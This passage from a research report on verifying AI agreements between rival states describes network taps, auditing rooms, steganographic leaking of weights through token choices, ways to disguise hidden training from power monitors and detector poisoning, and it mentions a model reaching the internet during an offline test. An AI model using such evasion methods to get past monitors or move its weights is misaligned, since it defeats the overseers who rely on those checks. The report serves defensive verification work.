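The other applies to models built from many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few are active at a time. A log of the active experts would indicate the kind of task, such as writing code or recalling facts, without revealing the text. It might expose a research laboratory that suddenly spent most of its compute on an unrelated kind of task, but it couldn't distinguish the researcher's router from the officer's. Reading the requests would reveal more but would also expose the research. A sealed machine could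 read them and release only totals by subject, though a small amount of misuse would be hard to notice in those totals. If 500 researchers send 200 requests a day each, an intelligence service that sends 1,000 a day adds 1% to the total.

The project could make claim 3 easier to check by declaring specific limits on use rather than a purpose. For instance, it could declare that only 500 named people can use the model, from terminals inside the two data centres, with no connection to a military network and no more than 120,000 requests a day. A verifier could check each of these limits. They would make large-scale military use difficult, but they wouldn't stop an officer from using the model through a researcher who has access.

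### What is deployable now

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as deployable, two as two to three years away, two as needing five to ten years of research, and one as speculative. "Deployable" means a major provider already sells a product that does the basic job. The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to claims 3 and 4, with a separate rating for how well each works when a state runs the model and wants to cheat.

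| Mechanism | What it could help to check | Readiness | Against a cheating state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request trail | Who uses the model | Deployable | Inadequate |
| Output filters | Whether safeguards are in place | Deployable | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | How much anyone uses the model | Deployable | Partial |
| Signed records of tool use and reasoning | Whether someone altered a record | Deployable | Partial |
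| Log of active experts | Kind of task | 2 to 3 years | Inadequate |
| Enclave attestation for inference | Which model and code ran | 2 to 3 years | Partial |
| Certificate for each output | Which input, weights and enclave produced it | 5 to 10 years | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Whether the declared weights produced the output | 5 to 10 years | Inadequate |

None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against such a state, and only the three marked "partial" offer even limited protection. Most depend on a cloud company reporting honestly, but a state can run the model on its own machines. Ansari marks rate limits "partial" because a deployer still needs the big platforms to reach commercial scale. That rating may be too generous here, since a project for internal use doesn't need that scale. The other two rely on signing keys that a state might obtain.

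These ratings are largely one person's judgements, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms in a random sample. They mostly describe products as companies sell them today. Some would probably improve if two governments negotiated for more, such as jointly guarded machines.

The certificate for each output would suit claims 3 and 4 best, because it would tie the response to both the weights and the code. Jin and colleagues' prototype does part of this but doesn't cover the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip's keys, but it would be slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days to generate the commitments and 18 more to produce the proof for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

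## Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

The checks on the model in use need a record of its answers that the project can't falsify, and a recorder on the data centre's cables could supply one. It would also help check claim 5, that the hypothetical project's weights stay in the two data centres and its tests run without internet access.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how two rival states could run such a recorder. Cankaya published the paper, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. It assumes that the developer's government may be colluding with all its companies to break the agreement, and that the verifier's government and companies may be colluding to steal the developer's secrets.

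### From the cable to the auditing room

The system starts with a physical boundary around a group of AI chips. Guards and sensors ensure that data can enter and leave only through known optical cables. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips, because the chips that run one copy of a model exchange most of their data among themselves. Training links many more chips, so the boundary may have to surround the whole cluster.

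A splitter on each cable copies the traffic. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres touch, and some of the light crosses from one to the other. A splitter has no electronics, so either government can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

The copy goes to a network tap, a small device that turns the traffic into hashes. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators. Cankaya wants the tap's functions fixed in its circuits, so that it has no software to attack. The tap hashes packets, the small units in which networks carry data, in groups, without checking whether they contain an answer, a file or a password. Each government records when a hash arrives. The tap doesn't add the time itself, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.

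The rival receives only the hashes. The project keeps the original traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what the hashes cover. For example, one entry might list hashes 5,000 to 5,040 as covering the answer to request 812. The rival can have any entry checked, so it doesn't have to trust the list.

To do so, the rival picks a random sample of hashes and sends its selection over a one-way link to a sealed auditing room in the project's own data centre. The project then has to enter the original traffic, along with the details needed to repeat the work, such as the batch size. Computers in the room go through four steps:

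1. They hash the original traffic and compare the results with the hashes that the rival has held since the recording.
2. They reassemble the packets into requests, answers and files, and check these against the project's list.
3. They re-run the declared workload and compare the output.
4. They screen the workload against the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.

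If the check finds no problem, it outputs only the hashes of the samples it checked. If it finds one, the output can include the hashes of the suspicious data. The rival never reads a prompt or receives any weights, and no confidential data leave the building, even in encrypted form.

Arms-control researchers have built similar systems for nuclear warheads. One, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements and shows inspectors only a pass or fail result. The auditing room's task is harder because it must run programs that the two sides may not have written yet, including AI models that classify requests by purpose. Cankaya sees an advantage in this, since the two governments can re-examine old records with better software, and a cheat can't know in advance what that software will check for. But complex programs also have more flaws to attack, and an AI model could misclassify a carefully worded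 request.

### Why each side brings its own devices

Enclaves depend on a chip that both governments trust, and Cankaya recommends giving up on developing one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout the same, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

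In Cankaya's system, each government trusts only its own processors and simple optical parts that both can inspect. The rival builds the tap that hashes the traffic, because it needs to know that the hashes are correct. The tap might hide secrets in what it sends, so a splitter gives the project a copy of the outgoing hashes, and the project checks them against hashes it computes from its own record of the traffic.

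A rigged tap could still leak information by sending correct hashes with tiny variations in their timing or in the light itself. To prevent this, the project puts a relay behind the tap, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back again and sends the hashes on at its own pace. So that the rival can check the relay, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the rival's tap for comparison.

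| Device | Who supplies it | What the other side fears | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | Either side | Hidden electronics | Inspects it in a laboratory |
| Tap | The rival | Secrets hidden in the hashes | Recomputes every hash |
| Relay | The project | Missing or altered hashes | Compares the relay's output with what the tap sent |
| Auditing computers | The project, the rival and a third party | A false result or a leak | Compares the results before any leave the room |

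At least three computers in the auditing room receive the same data, and no result comes out unless they agree. They should come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for a government to trust fully. Each side can therefore use a small device of its own to control ordinary AI chips. The device gives the chips the declared input but withholds the declared output, so a compromised chip can match that output only by doing the calculation.

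This arrangement makes a result hard to fake but easy to block, because a single faulty computer causes a disagreement. Someone could also use a deliberate fault to send an outsider one bit of information, such as a yes or a no. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate. The auditing room also needs stricter isolation than the rest of the data centre, because it is where the rival's programmable machines work on the project's weights. But the room might take up only three racks, which would make it more practical to guard closely.

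If zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough, Cankaya would use them instead of the auditing room. For a model with 13 billion parameters, an existing system took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If none of them broke the rules, the rival could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of all requests did.

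These figures are far more encouraging than the estimate Karvonen and colleagues cite, of 18 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer. The difference seems to arise because that estimate counts a separate pass for each token. At 803 seconds each, 2,000 passes would take almost 19 days, whereas one pass over the finished answer checks every token together. However, the proofs don't yet reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

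### The gateway design

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the recording equipment. Its "Secure Gateway Device" sits where the data centre connects to the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and removes places where somebody could hide a message.

A computer that opens a connection chooses a port number to identify it. It can send one hidden bit per connection by choosing between two numbers, and 1,000 connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones. If one government chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them too, so each government commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the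 gaps between them carry no information.

The hashes could reveal secrets. A service that sends an answer one token at a time might produce a separate hash for each token. If the model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the rival could hash every token and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues measured its speed only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that 100,000 chips answering requests at full capacity would send about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. The gap is less serious than it sounds because other researchers have built devices that clean packets at 100 gigabits a second, and a programmable chip that costs about $4,000 should be able to hash 410 gigabits a second. But nobody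 has yet run these parts together at full speed, with two governments checking each other's devices.

Cost doesn't seem to be a major obstacle. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would take up 1,260 petabytes. The disks to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

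The design relies on other measures to find undeclared data centres and decide whether recorded work was allowed, and on guards to close every other route out of the building. It also does little about hidden messages in incoming data. A secret training run could finish inside the data centre, and the gateway would have nothing unusual to record until somebody tried to take out the weights or use the model from outside. Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips could make such a run impractical.

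### How quickly the weights could leak

A recorder alone can't keep the weights inside the data centre, because the project could hide them in answers that look normal. At some positions in an answer, several tokens would be plausible, and a program could encode other data in its choices among them.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much data an intruder who has taken over a company's servers could hide in this way. In their system, a trusted log records every request, answer and random seed, and an isolated machine checks a random selection with a shared-seed test like that of Karvonen and colleagues. A token that is too unlikely to have come from an honest run sets off an alarm, so a careful intruder can hide data only where rounding could explain the difference.

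Rinberg and colleagues tested open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. With the check in place on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the answers' theoretical capacity for hidden data, at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. If the weights take up a terabyte and the servers send out a terabyte a day, stealing them would take more than 200 days instead of one. That would leave time to find the intruder, and the model might be outdated before the copy was complete. The 0.5% figure is an upper bound on how much data any method could hide without setting off the alarm, and a real intruder would probably hide less.

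The bound is a share of the traffic, so the time it takes to leak a terabyte depends on how much the data centre sends out. Cankaya and colleagues applied the bound to 200,000 chips answering requests at full capacity. At about 0.1 hidden bits per token, the leak could reach 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a terabyte in less than three days.

The hypothetical project is much better placed because it doesn't serve the public. Suppose it sends out no more than 120,000 answers a day, each 2,000 tokens long.

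| Route | Largest hidden flow | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| A terabyte of unchecked answers a day | 1 terabyte a day | 1 day |
| The same answers with checks | 5 gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| Checked answers from 200,000 chips at full capacity | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| Checked answers from the hypothetical project | 3 megabytes a day | About 900 years |
| A radio or power-line signal limited to 1 kilobit a second | 11 megabytes a day | About 250 years |

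Stealing a compressed copy of the weights would take less time, but the difference would not matter in the last two rows. A limit on requests, which the project might declare to support claim 3, would therefore also help to confine the weights. The last row comes from Cankaya's advice not to try to eliminate hidden signals completely. Using jamming and power-line filters to keep them below a few kilobits a second is much easier and is enough to stop anyone from sending out a large model.

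Rinberg and colleagues' bound depends on a tamper-proof log, an honest checking machine and a secret choice of samples, all of which the model's owner can arrange. When the bound is applied to a state, as in claim 5, the owner is the suspect, so the taps and the auditing room have to provide them. The two governments should also choose the random seeds jointly. Otherwise the project could answer each request several times with different seeds, send the version that carried its message, and still pass every check.

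Besides answers, the outgoing traffic includes commands that engineers send and files they download, and Cankaya leaves open how much of this a re-run could explain. The hypothetical project may also have good reason to send its weights from one data centre to the other. The rival would need recorders at both ends to confirm that everything that left one building arrived at the other and went nowhere else.

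Repeating a model's computations exactly, which Cankaya achieved for parts of a small model, could in principle reduce the data leaked through the model's answers to almost zero. It would not stop a technician from carrying data out on a drive, so Cankaya's system also has people watch who enters a data centre and what equipment they touch.

Broken and outdated servers need checking too, because they may leave with data on them. The rival could fill a server's memory with random data and then request the contents of random locations. Correct answers would show that nothing else remained. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their solid-state drives.

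The second half of claim 5 is simpler to check, because the tap around the testing machines should record no traffic while a test runs offline. Such a tap would, for example, have recorded the DNS queries through which one of OpenAI's models reached the internet in September 2026. Since a broken tap also records nothing, the tap should send a hash at regular intervals even when there is no traffic.

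### A cheat who has to stay hidden

A data centre offers many ways to hide a message, and nobody can block them all. Cankaya argues that this isn't necessary, because a state that secretly breaks an agreement has to avoid being found out. The argument builds on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. In their model, cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught, and *G* is what the cheat expects to gain.

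A project that cheats in secret has to avoid detection every time, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered can try again after each failure. Suppose the hypothetical project has a way around the safeguards that goes unnoticed 99% of the time, and it uses it once a day. Its chance of getting through a year undetected is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3%. Each layer of monitoring makes it harder to stay undetected. If the project switched off the tap, the rival would notice that the hashes had stopped. The project would have to replace them with false ones and, whenever the rival picked one, produce traffic that matched it and passed a re-run.

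The 3% figure assumes that each day's outcome is independent of the others, but a state that found a flaw in the tap might be able to exploit it every time. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret. Public attempts to break the system beforehand would help, but a capable state may still find a flaw that everyone else missed.

Cankaya's argument is also weaker for violations that only have to happen once. If somebody carries the weights past the guards on a drive, the project risks being caught only once, and no tap can recover the copy. The argument fits a slow leak of the weights through the model's answers much better, because the leak has to go undetected by sampling for months or years. Running a model without its safeguards also has to stay secret for as long as it continues, which gives the rival many chances to catch it.

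The consequences of getting caught depend on politics. If other governments would only protest when shown proof of cheating, even a 90% chance of detection might not deter a state that expected a lasting military advantage.

### Telling a violation from a malfunction

To penalise the project at all, the rival has to show that it cheated and didn't just have a technical problem. A check in the auditing room can fail in three ways. If the project can't supply traffic that matches a hash, it has clearly failed the check. If a re-run gives a different output, the project may have lied about the workload, but a hardware fault or an error in its records could also be the cause. If the auditing computers disagree with one another, the rival's own machine may be at fault.

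Suppose an honest project has about 12 unexplained mismatches a year, and cheating would add three more. If mismatches occur at random, the honest project would have 15 or more in nearly one year out of four. A rival that treated 15 mismatches as proof of cheating would often be wrong, but ignoring them would let any real cheating continue. Cankaya gives the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to.

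Rounding makes this worse. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) repeated honest answers from four open models. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of the answers contained at least one token that the repeat didn't reproduce. They also tried a simple version of the alarm from Rinberg and colleagues, which went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. It went off in nearly every honest series of 250 answers. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce seven or eight false alarms over 250 answers of 300 tokens each.

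Their own detector collects evidence over many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain, and otherwise falls slightly. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of setting it off, however long monitoring runs, and no honest series did so in the experiments. When the attacker didn't know the random seeds, the detector typically needed between 6 and 14 answers to catch the leak. It missed some slower leaks by attackers who knew the seeds, and a state that runs its own model would normally know them.

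The 1% limit applies only while the requests, the model and the software stay similar to those used to set up the detector. A project that updates its software every week would need new settings each time. An alarm also doesn't show what caused it, since a faulty update could push the score past 200, as a deliberate leak would.

Cankaya proposes that the two governments first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical. They would also agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they can attribute a problem to error or malice. The paper doesn't specify the steps, but the two sides might first repeat the calculation on different hardware, then take a larger sample from the same hour, and finally let a joint team examine the server. An innocent project would have reason to cooperate, but it might refuse if it suspected the rival of causing false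 alarms to see inside the data centre, and a project with something to hide could give the same reason for refusing.

### The first tests on real hardware

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes a plan to let outsiders attack a verification system on working machines. Lucid will equip two eight-chip NVIDIA H100 servers at a government-funded research institute that uses its cluster for everyday work. These details come from Lucid's own announcement.

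The first version is meant to check where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. A team from the institute will try to defeat it with methods such as false power readings, forged attestations and hidden network connections. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and Lucid and the institute must agree before testing on how to publish the results, including any failures. Over 18 months, Lucid wants to estimate the chips' computing work from their power use with an error of at most 10%. It also wants to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and any network traffic above an approved level, and to repair every serious weakness found in testing.

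Unlike Cankaya's system, Lucid's relies partly on enclaves and records measurements of the traffic without keeping the contents, so a rival couldn't later ask to see a sample. For claim 5, an alarm at a set level of traffic would catch someone copying the weights quickly, but not someone leaking them slowly through ordinary answers. Lucid also plans to develop a re-running system for the institute to attack.

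The engineering firm Amodo is working on a pilot closer to Cankaya's system, combining network taps with re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Lucid's testbed as already in operation, but Lucid's announcement seems to describe a project that is just starting. Neither company appears to have published test results by early October 2026. Lucid says that its testbed is not a "treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has yet worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

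## What can be learned from the chips without seeing code

The hypothetical project's sixth claim is that no other frontier training takes place. A recorder on the cables can't confirm this, because a secret run could finish inside the building without sending anything out. But the rival can use compute accounting to check whether the project has enough spare chip time for a second run. The rival subtracts the hours whose use it has verified from the total that the chips supply.

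For the project's 72 million chip-hours a month, the account might look like this.

| Use of the chips | Chips | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 10,000 | 7.2 million | A power meter reads zero |
| Answering requests, in small groups with slow outside links | 40,000 | 28.8 million | The links are too slow for a large training run |
| Declared training and experiments | 45,000 | 32.4 million | A trusted data centre re-runs samples |
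| Unexplained | 5,000 | 3.6 million | None |

Only the re-running involves code. The rival can check the rest with chip-level information. The account will be wrong if the project owns chips that aren't on the list, or if it trains a model on chips that it reports as answering requests.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would begin with inspectors who visit each data centre, count the chips and check their unique identifiers. Cameras would then monitor the racks, and both sides would monitor the doors, as the START treaty on nuclear arms provided for at missile factories. These measures need no new technology, but the project would have to let foreigners into its data centres.

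A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This doesn't require a visit, but the location is rough and the chip needs an internet connection. A state that extracted the chip's private key could also send the reply from somewhere else.

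New chips are easier to follow than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines. Inspectors at these sites could record every chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even if governments come to worry about small numbers of chips, because each chip has its own record.

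Chip tracking can't account for chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips, as many as the hypothetical project declares in total, would be 3% of that remainder.

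### Finding hidden sites

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, matched just 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular sites. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to track the chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A state could split a large run among 5,000-chip sites, each of which would fall below that limit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a state might not have to build anything new. The power needed for a given amount of computing also keeps falling. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate they cite, a site that needs 10 megawatts today could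 do the same work with about 2.4 megawatts in three years.

Inspecting buildings would also be intrusive. More than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI, and some data centres run classified government networks. Opening every medium-sized data centre to foreign inspectors would cause many disputes over buildings with no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still use satellites, intelligence services and whistleblowers to look for secret sites, but they wouldn't expect the agreement to depend on that search.

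Hidden chips become harder to find as dangerous training needs fewer of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly 16 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such agreements will fail first at finding hidden capacity. The rival in our example could become fairly confident that no second run takes place on the declared chips, but would still have to rely on spies and purchase records for the rest of claim 6.

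### Telling training from inference by power use

The rival also needs to know what the declared chips are doing. Training has a regular pattern of power use that answering requests lacks. In each step, the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. Power also dips briefly in each step during the optimiser update, when the program adjusts the weights, because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory.

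In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study that gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several groups have since measured how well such detection works:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into NVIDIA chips. They read power, temperature, memory use and six other quantities once a second on nine types of GPU.
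- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other programs.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe, but the detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else.
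- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one meter for a whole data centre.

| Measurement | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | 98.2% of all workloads classified correctly | 43% detected |
| Probe, trained on examples of training | 97% of all workloads classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
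| Probe, compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Meter for the whole site (simulated) | At least 96% detected within five minutes | 27% detected within five minutes, 87% within a day |

The most successful disguise against the counters and the first probe used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The operator mixes short LoRA updates into a stream of ordinary inference, so most of the recording is inference. Gargiulo and Kulp detected most of these cases by looking for the dip during the optimiser update. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with full training, a slowdown that would hurt a company but that a state might accept.

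A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters. A state could train a model while replaying earlier readings from a compliant workload. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore assume a tamper-resistant way to read the counters. A probe on the cable avoids this problem if the rival owns and guards the probe.

### Recording what permitted work looks like

Kimpson's method follows a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors get brief access to the project's code, confirm that a chip is running the declared inference, and record its power use. After that, they need only the power readings. To evade this check, the project has to imitate the power use of that particular workload, which is harder than just making training look like something else.

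In Kimpson's test, one chip alternated between permitted inference and short bursts of training. The detector caught all 188 bursts that counted, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the test used only one small model (168 million parameters), and the simulated cheat didn't adapt to the detector.

The weak point is the recording inspectors use to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set it, and the monitor then missed every stretch of one kind of disguised training. Inspectors would have had no warning, because the monitor raised no alarms on permitted work and still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training when tested on it. A project that secretly ran a little training during the inspectors' visit could therefore hide this kind of training for months.

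False alarms also become harder to manage as the number of chips grows. If the rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of 100,000 chips, the rival would receive about 270,000 alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is unreliable. Since a frontier run would occupy thousands of chips, the rival could wait until many neighbouring chips set off alarms together, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

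A meter for the whole site needs far less equipment. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough to detect a training run. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so they used a sonar method for tracking a drifting signal. Of the eight disguises they tested, only varying the amount of work in each step enormously defeated this method. In small experiments, training with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

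The power traces were all synthetic, however. In most of the simulations, the equipment between the chips and the meter passed the signal on unchanged, whereas batteries in a real data centre might smooth it. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other programs with a similar cycle would trigger it. It covers only training in which all the chips keep in step.

### How much work a power meter can miss

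The rival might also use a power meter to work out how much computing took place, whatever kind it was. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. But the energy an operation uses varies with the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the project controls. The project could do its declared work in an energy-saving way and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

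Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how large the hidden part could be. As a share of the machine's capacity, the energy budget allows at most

*β* = *h* × (*b* − *a*) / *k* + *E* / (*k* × *C*)

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest plausible amounts of energy that a declared operation uses, and *k* is the lowest amount that a hidden one uses. *E* is the uncertainty about the energy used for cooling and other overhead, and *C* is the machine's capacity in operations. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which can lower the limit further.

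Suppose the declared work takes up half the chips' capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.8. If the overhead is known exactly, the uncertainty in the declared work's energy use could conceal hidden work equal to 25% of capacity (*β* = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8).

On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst case for hidden work was 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. A cheating schedule that kept total energy looking normal hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

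For the hypothetical project, 41% would be equivalent to 41,000 chips. Even 5.9% would be 4.2 million chip-hours a month, slightly more than the 3.6 million left unexplained in the account above. These are rough conversions from measurements on a few older chips, but they suggest that a power meter alone can't account for all the chip-hours. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which the rival has to establish in some other way.

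### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

The rival could instead make large training runs impractical on some of the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed groups, or pods, of chips that communicate quickly with one another but very slowly with anything outside the pod. A looser version would set an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them. Scher and Thiergart favour pods because the two sides could build them from modified network equipment and check them with inspections and cameras, without seeing any code.

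Pods work because training needs far more communication than text generation. When many pods train one model together, each normally has to share its proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, those changes come to 2 terabytes, which would take about 23 days to send once over a link of 1 megabyte a second. The same link can carry the text if the pod handles 100,000 tokens a second, because at 4 bytes each they need only 0.4 megabytes a second.

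Scher and Thiergart made a similar calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary training would need 131 gigabytes a second of bandwidth in each direction, about 1.5 million times the maximum of 85 kilobytes a second for inference.

Such a limit would also hinder legitimate work. At the 125 kilobytes a second that Scher and Thiergart propose, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. They therefore suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. The rival would have to monitor what passes through this connection, because a training run could use it too. Images and video would often exceed the limit, so many pods might have to handle only text.

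### Training across slow links

The gap of 1.5 million holds only if pods exchange full-sized updates after every step, which they don't have to do. CocktailSGD, a method that Scher and Thiergart cite, compressed updates by a factor of 117 without harming the results of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If the trillion-parameter project compressed its updates a hundredfold, each update would be 20 gigabytes and take less than six hours to send at 1 megabyte a second.

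Pods can also exchange updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well as one trained in the usual way. If each step in our example took 40 seconds, 500 steps would take as long as sending one compressed update, so a pod could send one update while it worked on the next, with little waiting.

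These savings probably don't combine so neatly. The compression result comes from fine-tuning, and a 1.1-billion-parameter model in a follow-up to DiLoCo did slightly worse than with ordinary training, even with 125 steps between exchanges. As a rough guess, Scher and Thiergart assume that the two methods together reduce the required bandwidth by a factor of 10,000. For the Llama model, that leaves 13.1 megabytes a second, still about 150 times what inference needs. Their suggested limit lies between those two rates and would make such a training run about 100 times slower.

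The paper also considers a project that gives each pod a few layers of a much larger model. The pods pass intermediate results to each other without sharing their weight changes. At 125 kilobytes a second, this would process about 12 tokens a second. Even with a hundredfold improvement, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Google had by then trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but fast networks connected them. In 2025, *INTELLECT-2* moved reinforcement learning outside the data centre by having untrusted computers generate the model's attempts. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that training across scattered sites will work with little loss, and conclude that an agreement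 has to cover small data centres too. The 2026 proposal to restrict frontier AI research also treats decentralised training as a threat to verification. This evidence does not show that a frontier model can be trained over links of 1 megabyte a second, but a government would be unwise to assume that this will stay impossible.

Reinforcement learning is a particular worry because much of the work is generating text. A pod could generate this text at its normal speed and send it out through the slow link, and the project could then use it elsewhere to adjust the weights. The pod might rarely need new weights if it can work with slightly outdated ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits may not slow training much if most of its compute goes into generating data.

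### Testing what is in a chip's memory

A memory challenge checks that a chip has no spare memory for undeclared work. Training usually takes more memory than inference because the chip has to hold the weights, the proposed changes to them and the optimiser state. Cankaya would use a version of this test on servers that leave a data centre, but in principle the test could also work on chips in use.

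Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and its declared work needs 60. The rival fills the other 20 with random data and keeps a copy. It then asks for the contents of randomly chosen blocks at unpredictable times. If the project has overwritten 10% of the random data, a request for 50 blocks has a 99.5% chance of including at least one overwritten block. The data must be truly random, because the chip could compress a regular pattern or regenerate it from a short formula.

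The project could move the random data to another machine and fetch blocks of it when the rival asks for them. A deadline for answering prevents this if outside links are slow. At 1 megabyte a second, fetching a gigabyte of blocks takes about 17 minutes, while reading them from the chip's own memory takes a fraction of a second. The rival would also have to fill or disconnect any nearby drives.

Inference complicates the test because its memory use varies with the number and length of conversations. If the project reserves a generous margin for busy periods, it can use that margin for something else when demand is low. The challenge also doesn't show what the declared 60 gigabytes contain. Checking that requires reading the memory and comparing it with the declared program.

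### A secure processor beside each chip

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) is a family of designs for a device that could monitor an AI chip. A small secure processor sits beside the chip and handles everything that goes in or out. An enclosure surrounds both and can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload. It could also count operations or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with.

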